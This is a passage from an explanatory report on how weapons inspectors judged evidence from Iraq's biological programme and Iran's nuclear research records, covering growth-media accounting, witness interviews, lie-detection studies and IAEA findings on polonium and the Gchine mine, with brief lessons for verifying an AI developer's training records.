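The 17.75 tonnes are easy to mistake for the missing 17, but inspectors could destroy only media they had found.

### The wrong kind of building

UNSCOM had also been comparing Al Hakam with a normal feed plant. The design for its animal house included costly filters for both incoming and outgoing air, which Iraq said were meant to prevent the spread of animal diseases. A building would need such filters for infecting animals but not for feeding trials. A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building at the site. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, it said that particular page was lost. Iraq also could not produce any public announcement of the plant, which it now called one of the largest of its kind in the world.

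Al Hakam was also far too small to make economic sense as an animal-feed plant. Taha put Iraq's annual need for single-cell protein at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes. The largest fermenter under development at the plant, with a capacity of 50,000 litres, would have yielded about 500 tonnes. According to Spertzel, commercial producers do not bother with fermenters smaller than 100,000 litres.

This evidence was weaker than the media accounting, because governments do build uneconomic factories and secretive governments guard them. Safety equipment was especially hard to interpret. Until 1994 some inspectors took the lack of containment at Al Hakam as a sign that the plant was harmless, and in 1995 UNSCOM cited its air filters as a sign that it was not. Both observations could be correct, since they concerned different equipment, but an inspector who relied on either one would have been guessing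 how much danger Iraqi managers would tolerate.

### The admission and the defection

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995. In March Iraq submitted a new declaration, which repeated that it had run only a small defensive research programme with ten staff. Taylor recalls that around that time at least two members of the Security Council began pressing to lift trade sanctions, and that the evidence about the growth media convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme. In April UNSCOM reported more cautiously that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to produce biological weapons.

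On 1 July 1995 Iraqi officials admitted to running an offensive biological programme and making large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They still denied putting any into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from inspectors, who had been investigating Iraq's growth media among other things. Iraq also wanted sanctions lifted, and had offered to discuss the biological question if it saw progress towards that. After the inspectors' accounting of the media, Iraq could no longer settle the question by claiming that the media were for hospitals.

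Iraq made the admission more than five weeks before Hussein Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and defected to Jordan. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. The October 1995 edition of the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* gives these dates, so his defection cannot have prompted the admission, although many people credit him with it.

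In those five weeks Iraq drafted another declaration. UNSCOM's experts strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media use until they accounted for the missing tonnes. The experts advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August. By then Iraq knew the total the inspectors were looking for, so figures that added up were much weaker evidence than they would have been in 1991.

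Kamel's departure prompted Iraq to withdraw, on 17 August, the declaration it had submitted thirteen days earlier and to admit filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq also named more production sites, including a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah where workers had made botulinum toxin from November 1990 to mid-January 1991. Inspectors had been visiting this plant since 1991 and had concluded that it was legitimate. A foreign company had built it to make foot-and-mouth vaccine, and Iraq had needed only minor changes to use it for toxin. Inspectors could infer from the growth-media accounting that somebody had grown bacteria on a large scale, but not that the product had gone into warheads or that part of it came from a real vaccine plant.

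On 20 August UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, complained publicly that Iraq had handed over no documents to support its new account. Shortly afterwards an Iraqi general suggested that he stop on his way to the airfield at a farm the general said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found boxes containing well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and computer disks. Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed all such papers. Its officials now blamed Kamel, saying he had hidden information and ordered staff not to disclose it.

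Unlike the hospital papers, most of these records appeared to come from the sites where the work had been done, but Iraqi officials had chosen them. In 1991 site directors had received orders to pack up "important documents", which they took to mean papers on production technology. Most of what the team found concerned the nuclear programme, and the biological papers seemed to be a fraction of what must once have existed. UNSCOM believed that Iraq still had more, particularly production records and papers on its suppliers. Inspectors could learn a lot from the boxes, but they could not conclude from a missing record that something had never happened.

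### Insecticide with a second purpose

In 1995 Iraq also admitted that it had developed the feed project as a cover story, and UNMOVIC concludes that the insecticide had the same function. Multiple sources later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that the insecticide work of 1991 to 1996 had provided cover for Al Hakam's equipment and capability. *Bacillus thuringiensis* was a convenient choice because the same process could produce anthrax with minor changes.

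Neither UNMOVIC nor the Survey Group found evidence that Iraq made biological weapons at Al Hakam after 1991. The insecticide work gave Iraq a reason to keep the buildings, the fermenters and a staff who knew how to use them. The Survey Group judged that this work had improved Iraq's knowledge of how to dry anthrax on a large scale, even if no anthrax was dried there. UNMOVIC acknowledges that Iraq may also have wanted the civilian products themselves, which the plant could make when it was not needed for weapons.

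Tests of the insecticide did not settle its purpose. UNSCOM took samples in mid-1995 and found the gene for the insect-killing protein in only one colony of the bacteria. The missing gene could indicate a sham, but UNMOVIC points out that an unstable strain could also have lost it during production. The powder was also fine enough to inhale, and the Survey Group never got a good explanation for this. UNMOVIC thought the most likely cause was the clay that workers mixed into the product.

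The response to the failures may be more informative. A researcher at another Iraqi institute tested batches from Al Hakam and found many inactive. In July 1995 the samples killed fewer than a quarter of the larvae. He told inspectors that he had never visited the plant and had not followed up on the results. This may have been ordinary neglect, or it may have happened because nobody in charge needed the insecticide to work.

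## 1991 to 2004: interviewing weapons scientists

In 1991 the ordinary staff of the Al Dawrah vaccine plant knew things that inspectors did not. Most of the people who made botulinum toxin there had come from Al Hakam, the supposed animal-feed plant. But according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, everyone at Al Dawrah must have noticed the new walls in several areas, and also that the site had changed hands, because that affected who paid their salaries. In four years of visits, inspectors never questioned the ordinary staff.

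UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) describes an exchange of letters in May 1991 in which Iraq agreed that inspectors had the right to conduct interviews, copy records and take samples. Later agreements cover who else may be in the room during an interview, which matters a great deal to a nervous employee.

### Who may be in the room

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, inspectors may interview anyone who works at a facility, but only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". Those representatives may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that a question is relevant, the team submits it in writing for the government to answer. Inspectors can record a refusal in their report, but they cannot compel an answer. The government also arranges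 the interpreters, so an employee might have to answer through someone her own government chose.

These limits have a reasonable purpose, since chemical companies have trade secrets that an inspector who could ask anything might go looking for. The treaty allows broader interviews after a suspected attack. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, inspectors may also interview eyewitnesses, people who may have been exposed and the medical staff who treated them. Few of these people depend on the suspected facility for their jobs.

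The Security Council imposed much stricter terms on Iraq. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, almost four years after inspectors had last worked in the country. Iraq had to give UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could hold interviews inside Iraq or abroad, exclude Iraqi officials, and help witnesses leave the country with family members. They could also demand the names of everyone who had ever worked on Iraq's weapons programmes, so Iraq could not offer only a few reliable spokesmen.

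On paper, this was about as strong as a right to interview can be. But the resolution placed the duty on the Iraqi government, and it did not cover the case of a scientist who came to an interview but declined to speak in private.

### Private interviews in Baghdad

By 28 January 2003, two months after inspections resumed, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a press statement from the IAEA (2003). One man came to the Al Hayat Hotel with an official and would not go ahead without a witness. A few days earlier, an IAEA (2003) team had flown by helicopter to a site in the north to interview someone in private. He declined, and the team interviewed him with an Iraqi official present. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reports that people would speak only if an official was in the room or the interview was held at the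 monitoring directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with the inspectors.

Officials were already hard to avoid because the government sent escorts, known as minders, on every inspection. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix 2003) that there had often been as many as five minders for each inspector. He persuaded Iraq in January 2003 to reduce the ratio to about one to one.

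Iraq also promised on 20 January to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Three people who had previously refused agreed just before Blix arrived in Baghdad for talks on 8 February. Blix found their interviews informative, but by 14 February nobody else had agreed. The timing suggests that the government was deciding who would talk, rather than the scientists themselves.

Some people agreed to be alone with the inspectors if they could tape the conversation. In March a chemical researcher insisted on this and UNMOVIC cancelled the interview. The IAEA counted it as the fifth private interview since 28 February that did not happen because of a condition set by the interviewee, while nine had taken place. Blix had told the Council that interviews with no third party and no tape would be the most credible. A scientist could use a tape to prove that he had revealed nothing, but officials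 could also use it to prepare the next witness.

Nobody outside Iraq could easily tell whether the scientists who asked for minders were hiding something. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Saddam Hussein had threatened scientists and their families, and had made scientists sign documents accepting that they could be put to death for revealing information. If so, even a scientist with nothing to reveal would have wanted a witness, since his government might otherwise suspect him of inventing something to please the inspectors. A scientist with something to hide would have wanted one too, so the request was almost no evidence of guilt (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

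Inspectors eventually got some long interviews. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes one of about four hours with a senior scientist and two of about two and a half hours each, with a missile expert and a chemical engineer. The Iraq Inquiry records that by 7 March Blix thought Iraq was encouraging interviewees to drop their conditions. He still doubted that anyone inside the country could speak free of pressure, and he planned to request interviews abroad. Inspections ended on 18 March, before any interviews abroad had taken place. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the final count as 14 private interviews out of 54 requested.

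A scientist interviewed abroad might take his wife and children with him but not his parents, brothers and cousins, whom the government could still punish. Blix had told reporters in December that UNMOVIC would not abduct anyone or act as a defection agency.

### Lessons the inspectors recorded

UNMOVIC's staff later wrote a frank account of their methods and UNSCOM's. Interviews were difficult partly because inspectors prepared poorly. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors often asked vague questions, hoping a revealing answer would give them something to follow up, but this "did not prove productive". Few inspectors knew any interviewing techniques. UNMOVIC's staff recommended that a team know the subject thoroughly and decide in advance who would ask which question, and when.

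Inspectors also had trouble establishing what people had said. Many interpreters came from other Arab countries and missed local expressions, and hardly any could have known the vocabulary of both missile guidance and microbiology. A second translator often read a document differently from the first. Some audio recordings were unintelligible, and some video was almost useless. When inspectors compared notes after an interview, they found they had understood the same answers very differently.

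It was dangerous to treat an interviewee's answer like sworn testimony. Some inspectors dissected a witness's exact words and looked for contradictions with what he or a colleague had said before, although the words might have been the interpreter's. Many Iraqi scientists spoke good English and could answer without an interpreter, but a person using a foreign language can easily say something he does not mean. UNMOVIC concluded that interviewees should always have the right to speak their own language.

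The missile inspectors found documents more reliable than interviews, since memories fade and two people can describe the same event differently. But UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* warns that deception can influence both. It rates interviews as useful when inspectors combine them with other methods, and gives the nerve agent VX as an example. In 1991 Iraq declared only laboratory research on VX. Inspectors obtained purchase records showing large imports of the ingredients, and former suppliers corroborated them. Interviews with Iraqi scientists and technicians then helped inspectors identify gaps in the declaration, though most of the proof came from other sources. In 1996 Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes of VX.

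The most serious lesson was that the large amount of false information Iraq supplied in the early 1990s had a lasting effect. UNMOVIC found that it made it "almost impossible" for the country to provide evidence that would dispel the suspicion that it was still hiding something. The biological inspectors stopped checking declarations and began to work like detectives. After 1995 they increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had no weapons left, which UNMOVIC concedes is often impossible for any country.

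Iraq had made its disarmament harder to prove by secretly destroying weapons and the records in 1991. In February 2003 it tried to make up for this by providing a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons materials. Blix welcomed the list because his experts doubted that they could measure how much material workers had poured into the ground 12 years before. Inspectors could have questioned the 83 people separately and compared their accounts. But Iraq had chosen the names, and without the original records inspectors had little to check the accounts against.

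### True denials and a false witness

The denials of 2003 were largely true. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2007, UNMOVIC judged that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate, with a few exceptions.

One exception shows how a witness can lie about a detail while telling the truth about the main point. In 2004 Iraqi scientists admitted to the Survey Group that they had destroyed biological agent at an undeclared site. The Associated Press reported in 2005 that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been afraid to say so. If that is right, they lied to protect themselves from Hussein. An inspector who caught the lie about the location would naturally have inferred, wrongly, that the anthrax still existed.

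Blix had tried not to make that kind of inference. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (Blix, 2003), he described how Iraqi officials asked for the benefit of the doubt, like a defendant presumed innocent. He replied that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it did not. This was fair, but it gave an honest scientist no way to help, because a country would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them.

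Meanwhile, some governments believed a lying witness, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on trailer-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons. The Germans passed reports of his interviews to the United States, whose analysts had almost no opportunity to question him themselves. Powell used his account in the speech of 5 February. No such laboratories existed, and in 2011 the engineer told the Guardian that he had invented them to bring down Saddam Hussein.

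He was interviewed outside Iraq with no Iraqi official listening, the conditions that Blix thought produced the most credible testimony. Such an interview removes the pressure to protect the government, but not a witness's other motives, such as a hope of asylum or hatred of the regime. He was also an engineer, so he could supply convincing technical detail.

Some of that detail could be checked. A commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported to President Bush in 2005, found that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts supposed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Because they already believed Iraq was deceptive, they could treat evidence against the witness as further evidence of deception.

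Iraq's earlier lies help to explain both mistakes. Officials who remembered the false hospital papers and the feed plant had good reason to distrust Iraq's denials and to find accusations against it plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector from Biopreparat, had also correctly described a programme that outsiders had doubted. UNMOVIC lists Curveball's information among the intelligence that misled inspectors, but notes that other governments supplied accurate information, including data on Iraq's imports of growth media. Suppliers' records supported the growth media data, whereas Curveball's story depended mainly on his own testimony.

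### How well people detect lies

Experiments give little reason to think that a better judge of character would have avoided these mistakes. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged, without special equipment or training, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Police officers and others with relevant professional experience did no better than anyone else.

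These figures show that an inspector learns little from her impression that a witness is honest. She would believe 61% of truthful witnesses and 53% of liars, so her belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. If the odds that a declaration was true were 9 to 1 before the interview, they would rise to about 10.4 to 1. This assumes that she performs like the average judge in these experiments. Most of the judges watched or heard strangers telling lies of little consequence. Liars with more at stake might be easier to detect, but they would also have more reason to prepare.

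One reason for the poor results is that liars do not behave very differently from other people. In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke re-examined research on signs of lying, such as fidgeting or a raised voice. He argued that many of the reported effects could be exaggerated, because the studies were small and researchers are more likely to publish positive results. If he is right, inspectors would gain little from learning to watch for nervousness, which honest people also show when they are frightened.

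The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure in an attempt to measure such reactions. The National Research Council reviewed the evidence on the polygraph's accuracy for the United States government in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council found that it distinguished lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly, when examiners asked about a specific incident and the people tested had no training in beating the machine. The council was much more sceptical about using the polygraph to screen employees.

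The Council explained the problem with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies. Suppose examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten. With an accuracy at the high end of what the research supported, 1,606 people would fail, and 1,598 of them would be innocent. A spy would be about five times as likely to fail as an innocent employee (a likelihood ratio of 5), but spies are so rare in this group that only one in 200 of the people who failed would be a spy. Examiners could make the test more lenient, but they would then miss most of the spies. An inspectorate that tested every employee at every declared laboratory would have the same problem. Fear would also have made the scientists in Baghdad poor subjects for a polygraph, which measures arousal.

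Interviewers can detect lies much better when they have evidence that the witness does not know they have. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006) by having 82 police trainees interview 82 mock suspects, some guilty of a staged theft and some innocent. All the interviewers had evidence against their suspect. The researchers had taught half of them to keep it hidden while they asked for a full account and then asked questions that covered the evidence. Innocent people tend to mention the incriminating facts because they have no reason to leave them out, while guilty people often avoid or deny them and so contradict evidence they have not yet seen.

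The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. If the trained interviewers were wrong equally often about guilty and innocent suspects, their judgment that a suspect was truthful would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.8, enough to raise the odds of truthfulness from 9:1 to about 53:1. The improvement came from comparing what suspects said with independent facts, which requires no skill at reading faces.

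This was a single experiment with volunteers and a simple crime, in which the evidence was reliable and each suspect faced one interview. A weapons laboratory or an AI developer would have lawyers, weeks to prepare and many employees. The method also depends on surprise, which is hard to achieve under the Chemical Weapons Convention because an official who sits in on the first interview hears every question and can brief the next witness. If the official objects to a question, the inspectors may have to put it in writing, and the government will learn what interests them before it replies. Taping interviews in Baghdad would have revealed the inspectors' questions in much the same way.

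### Questions that can be checked

Inspectors therefore learn most from interviews when they question several people separately about technical details they can check against records. At Al Dawrah, they could have asked maintenance workers when the new walls went up and compared the answers with payroll records or builders' invoices. The workers might have lied, but they would have had to invent matching dates and reasons without knowing in advance what they would be asked.

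The biomedical institute with the DNA model could face questions of this kind. An inspector might ask three engineers, one at a time, when the training run first failed, what they blamed and which saved version they restarted from. She could compare their answers with the experiment log and the bills from the chip rental company. Honest people forget dates and disagree about whose fault something was, so three identical accounts of a confusing week would be a reason to ask who had briefed them. If the accounts fit the records, she would have good evidence that the run happened as the institute described, though not that it had only one use.

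A question about who made a decision can also lead to a document. If an engineer says that a request for more chips came from outside the biology group, the inspector can ask for the message and find out who sent it. She can then check his answer without having to trust him.

Inspectors learn least from asking people what they intend. If the institute's director says the model is only for medicine, the inspector has no record to check the answer against, and even a sincere answer does not bind the director's sponsors.

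## 2003 to 2025: how inspectors judged Iran's research records

In September 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found traces of polonium in Iran. Polonium is a radioactive metal that can help start the chain reaction in some nuclear weapons. Iran had never mentioned working with it, according to CBS News' *Secret Iran Nuke Work*. Iranian officials said it came from civilian research that had ended about ten years earlier. The inspectors, who in Iraq had mostly judged factories and stockpiles, now had to work out from old paperwork what a few scientists had been trying to do.

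Under its 1974 safeguards agreement, Iran must declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none of it goes into weapons. In August 2007, after years of argument over undeclared work, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan. The IAEA put its remaining questions in writing, and Iran answered them one subject at a time, with documents. In February 2008, the IAEA published its conclusions on Iran's work with polonium, equipment for a university, and a uranium mine at Gchine in southern Iran.

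### Polonium and a reactor logbook

Scientists make polonium-210 by putting bismuth in a reactor, where some of its atoms absorb a neutron and then decay into polonium. The polonium's heat can power a battery. A mixture of polonium and beryllium gives off neutrons, which some bomb designs use as a trigger. According to NTI's *Tehran Nuclear Research Center (TNRC)*, Iran irradiated two bismuth targets in its Tehran reactor between 1988 and 1993, and described the work as a feasibility study for batteries.

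Iran told the IAEA that the research centre had asked its staff to suggest new projects, and that one scientist had proposed this one on his own initiative. The project's chemist later left the country, and the centre abandoned the project before finishing the polonium extraction. Iran supplied the project proposal, the literature searches behind it, the scientific committee's minutes and 1988 approval, and the complete reactor logbook for the period when the samples were inside.

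The logbook was probably the most valuable of these records. Operators had kept it to run the reactor, and it covered other people's work as well as the bismuth irradiation. An expert can use the irradiation times to estimate how much polonium the targets could have produced. The IAEA also inspected this reactor, so a rewritten logbook would have had to match what inspectors already knew.

The records do not show why the scientist wanted polonium. His proposal mentioned batteries as a possible use, and if it is genuine, he wrote it some 15 years before any inspector asked. But a scientist who secretly wanted polonium for a bomb trigger could also have mentioned batteries, and irradiating the bismuth would have left the same logbook entries. The small scale of the work, with only two targets, is somewhat reassuring, although a weapons programme might also start that small.

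### Magnets for a physics department

The former head of the Physics Research Centre, a military organisation in Tehran, had bought or tried to buy vacuum equipment, magnets, a balancing machine and a mass spectrometer. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2010) points out that all of these could be used in a nuclear programme or for unrelated work. A centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, needs good vacuums and carefully balanced rotors. University departments use similar equipment to teach physics and engineering.

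Iran said the head of the military centre had also taught at a technical university and had used his business contacts to buy the equipment for the university. To support this, Iran produced manuals for student experiments, funding requests and invoices. The funding requests were useful because they addressed why a physics department would buy equipment through him, which was the oddest part of the account. He also made statements himself, and inspectors who visited the university found equipment there.

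The manuals and the visits showed that the university could use such equipment and had some. They could not show where a magnet had been in the early 1990s, or whether someone else had used it first. Inspectors could not examine items that the supplier never delivered. Iranian institutions also held most of the papers.

*Anatomy of Iran's Deception and How Iran Benefited*, by Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, describes a collection of telexes to foreign suppliers from 1990 to 1993, most of them from the Physics Research Centre. The telexes often presented an inquiry as coming from Sharif University in Tehran but asked the supplier to reply to the centre's fax number. A supplier could therefore honestly have recorded the university as its customer. This makes an invoice in a university's name weaker evidence of who wanted the goods, though it does not prove that the centre used the particular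 equipment the inspectors saw.

### Who owned the Gchine mine?

Gchine is a small uranium mine with a mill that turns the ore into yellowcake, a powder that a country can make into reactor fuel or, after much more processing, a bomb. Iran first declared the site to the IAEA in May 2004. Nobody disputed that it was a uranium mine, but the IAEA wanted to know whether it had always belonged to Iran's civilian Atomic Energy Organization.

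By Iran's account, planners had considered the Gchine uranium mine in the mid-1990s but could not afford to develop it alongside Saghand, a larger project in central Iran. The next five-year plan provided the money, and Iran's atomic energy organisation decided on 25 August 1999 to build the mill at Gchine. It hired a new company, Kimia Maadan, which drew its core staff from the organisation's own ore-processing centre and employed about 100 people. The company ran into financial trouble, stopped work in June 2003 when its three-year contract ended, and was dissolved on 8 June.

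Iran supported this account with budgets, contracts and company papers, including records of the firm's registration and dissolution. The documents were detailed and consistent with one another. Many were new to the IAEA, although the two sides had been discussing Gchine since 2004. Unlike the reactor logbook, they contained little that inspectors could check against their own measurements.

### What "no longer outstanding" meant

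The IAEA accepted all three explanations in 2008, but it worded its conclusions differently.

| Subject | The IAEA's wording | What the wording covered |
|---|---|---|
| Polonium | Explanations "consistent with" its findings and other information; question "no longer outstanding at this stage" | The content and size of the experiments |
| University equipment | Replies "not inconsistent with" the stated use | The use of the equipment, with the physics centre's wider role left for later |
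| Gchine | Documents "consistent with" information it already had; question "no longer outstanding at this stage" | Who had owned and built the mine and mill |

"Consistent with" means the IAEA had its own information and Iran's account agreed with it. "Not inconsistent with" is weaker. It means nothing the IAEA knew contradicted Iran's account, which can happen simply because the IAEA knows little. "No longer outstanding at this stage" means the IAEA had no further questions for the time being. The IAEA added that it would keep looking for corroboration of its findings on polonium and Gchine.

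These phrases describe only how well the evidence fits a true declaration. If a government with a military mine could have produced equally consistent budgets and contracts, the likelihood ratio for those papers was close to 1.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which its Board of Governors had requested, deals partly with two sites, Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, about which Iran had left questions unanswered. The IAEA had run out of ways to investigate and declared both matters no longer outstanding, but pointed out that this did not mean they were resolved. It still believed that Iran had done undeclared work at both sites. The IAEA can therefore declare a matter no longer outstanding whether or not the government has answered its questions.

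### The decision in the archive

In 2018 Israel seized many documents, images and computer files in Tehran. They were about the Amad Plan, a secret Iranian defence ministry programme to build five nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, obtained some of the files and had them translated. In December 2018 Albright, Heinonen and colleagues published what they found about Gchine. Olli Heinonen had headed the IAEA's safeguards department when it examined Iran's papers in 2008.

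The most important file records the decisions of a group of senior officials. The military had started handing the Gchine mine over to the Atomic Energy Organization on 18 March 2003, soon after inspectors began examining Iran's undeclared enrichment work. The officials decided that the organization would declare Gchine to the IAEA as a mine under its supervision. They gave it until 8 April 2004 to consider contractors, either companies affiliated with it or Kimia Maadan, and to arrange the handover "in a way that it complies further with agency's inspection".

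A satellite image from August 2002 shows the mill almost finished, so the officials were largely choosing who would appear to have built it. Iran declared the mine six weeks after their deadline.

Much of the account Iran gave in 2008 may nevertheless have been true. An Amad planning table, written in about 2002, gives 1 June 1999 as the start date of a yellowcake project, less than three months before the date Iran gave for its decision to build the mill. Albright and colleagues think the five-year plans Iran described were probably the weapons programme's own, with the civilian organisation's name attached. If so, Iran only had to change the owner in its account and could keep the real mine, schedule and contractor, so most of the technical details would have survived checking.

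Albright and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Iran "may have produced incomplete or even falsified documentation". In *Gchine Coverup*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) described evidence that made falsification more likely, an official record of the dissolution of Kimia Maadan Natanz, which they believe was probably the same firm as Kimia Maadan. According to the typed text, the company decided to dissolve in December 2001 and the registry announced it on 7 February 2002. Someone had written later dates above these by hand, including 8 June 2003, the date Iran gave the IAEA.

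The registry's serial numbers support the typed dates. The company's announcement was number 32/40479, and an Iranian government database contains number 32/40478, from another company, dated 7 February 2002. Two announcements from 8 June 2003 have much lower numbers, 32/9117 and 32/9148. Whoever changed the dates could not easily have changed the sequence of announcements by unrelated companies.

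Albright and Burkhard had not seen the copy that the IAEA received, so they could not show that Iran had submitted a falsified version. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) no longer hedged this claim. According to newly released files, in about September 2004 a general warned the head of the Amad Plan to expect questions about Gchine and told him to prepare a "comprehensive scheme". This is good evidence that officials planned a false account, but without the IAEA's copy, we can still say only that the papers themselves may have been falsified.

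### Two earlier warning signs

An inspector could have doubted Iran's account without the archive. Iran said that Gchine would eventually produce 21 tonnes of uranium a year. A 1,000-megawatt power reactor, such as the one at Bushehr, needs about 250 tonnes for one reload of fuel, which Gchine would have taken about 12 years to produce. But about 20 tonnes a year could provide enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs. As with Iraq's growth media, the quantity fitted the suspected purpose much better than the declared one.

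But this mismatch in scale was weaker evidence than it looks. Albright and colleagues estimate that even Gchine and Saghand together would have supplied far less than half of what Bushehr needed each year, and they accept that Saghand was a civilian project. So Iran's civilian planners were apparently willing to build mines too small to meet its needs, perhaps to gain experience or to reduce imports a little.

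The other sign was Gchine's absence from the Red Book, a survey of the world's uranium that the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency publish every two years. The 2001 and 2003 editions list uranium elsewhere in Iran but no mine or mill at Gchine or in its province. An Iranian geological database listed a building-stone quarry at the site. Iran had been publicising its Saghand mine since the mid-1990s, although that mine did not open until 2013. Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to declare either mine at that stage, so its silence about Gchine broke no rule, but it is harder to explain why Iran publicised a mine that was years from production and kept quiet about one that was nearly ready.

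According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA's safeguards staff had privately concluded that Gchine was probably part of the military programme, but lacked proof and faced firm denials. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) partly supported that conclusion, mentioning information that the mine was "a potential source of uranium for use in undeclared nuclear activities" between 2000 and 2003, but it did not withdraw the 2008 finding.

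### Measurements that contradicted the records

In May 2025 the IAEA went further, concluding that ore from Gchine had supplied an undeclared pilot plant at Varamin, near Tehran, between 1999 and 2003. The plant had turned ore into uranium oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into the compounds needed for enrichment. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the agency's judgment that Varamin and two other sites had been "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s.

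Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, complain that the IAEA named the Gchine mine without explaining its role in the weapons programme. The IAEA also did not say whether its 2008 conclusion still stood. But if the mine had supplied a secret plant, the civilian history that Iran documented in 2008 was at best incomplete.

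The IAEA's strongest new evidence on Iran's research records came from measuring the uranium in laboratory waste. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran secretly made uranium metal. Iran declared the experiments in 2003, but inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium left in the waste, so they relied on Iran's figure. They measured it again in 2014 with better instruments, and any difference from Iran's figure was within the margin of error. In 2022, Iran dissolved the material at a plant in Isfahan, which allowed a much more accurate check.

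Nearly all of the laboratory's uranium came from one foreign supplier and contained a known proportion of a rare isotope, uranium-236. The proportion in the dissolving tank was lower, which meant that ordinary uranium without this isotope had mixed with it. Inspectors could calculate how much of the uranium had really come from the laboratory:

laboratory's share = uranium-236 proportion in the tank ÷ uranium-236 proportion in the laboratory's material

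If the proportion in the tank were nine tenths of the original, for example, nine tenths of the uranium would have come from the laboratory and the rest from elsewhere. The actual calculation showed that the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had declared, and the difference was far larger than the margin of error. The waste had been under IAEA seal since 2003, so the mistake had to be in the original declaration. Iran replied that the tank had contained leftovers from earlier work. It submitted corrected accounts in February 2024 but withdrew them that October. The IAEA still does not know where the missing uranium went.

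Inspectors could also check Iran's explanations of uranium particles they had found at Varamin and at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran. Iran said Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, but neither the samples nor satellite images supported this. At a meeting on 28 May 2025, Iran blamed sabotage by a network with foreign links and handed over official documents in Persian, media material and two printed emails. The IAEA replied that these were not enough to change its assessment and asked for evidence from the security cameras at Turquzabad. Iran had said it installed the cameras only after publicity about the site in September 2018, but the IAEA had photographs, some from Iranian media, that showed them there earlier.

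### The polonium finding since 2008

The IAEA appears never to have overturned its finding on polonium. In 2014 its director general, Yukiya Amano, said at a public event that the IAEA wanted to clarify the issue. Arms Control Law's *Breaking News Update on the Polonium Issue* (2014) objected that the IAEA had settled it six years earlier. Amano's remark may have been careless, or he may have had the weaker meaning of "no longer outstanding" in mind. The May 2025 report does not mention polonium.

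The seized archive gives modest support to Iran's account. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Neutron Source* (2019), Iran planned to trigger its weapons with uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium and a heavy form of hydrogen. The compound lasts much longer than polonium, which decays and needs regular replacement. The IAEA likewise concluded in 2025 that Iran had made uranium-based neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian and tested them with explosives in 2003. A programme with this design did not need polonium, but Iran could still have considered polonium in 1988 and rejected it. The reactor logbook cannot rule that out.

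### Iran's reply

Iran rejects the whole assessment. It objects to both the evidence and the procedure in its reply, which the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

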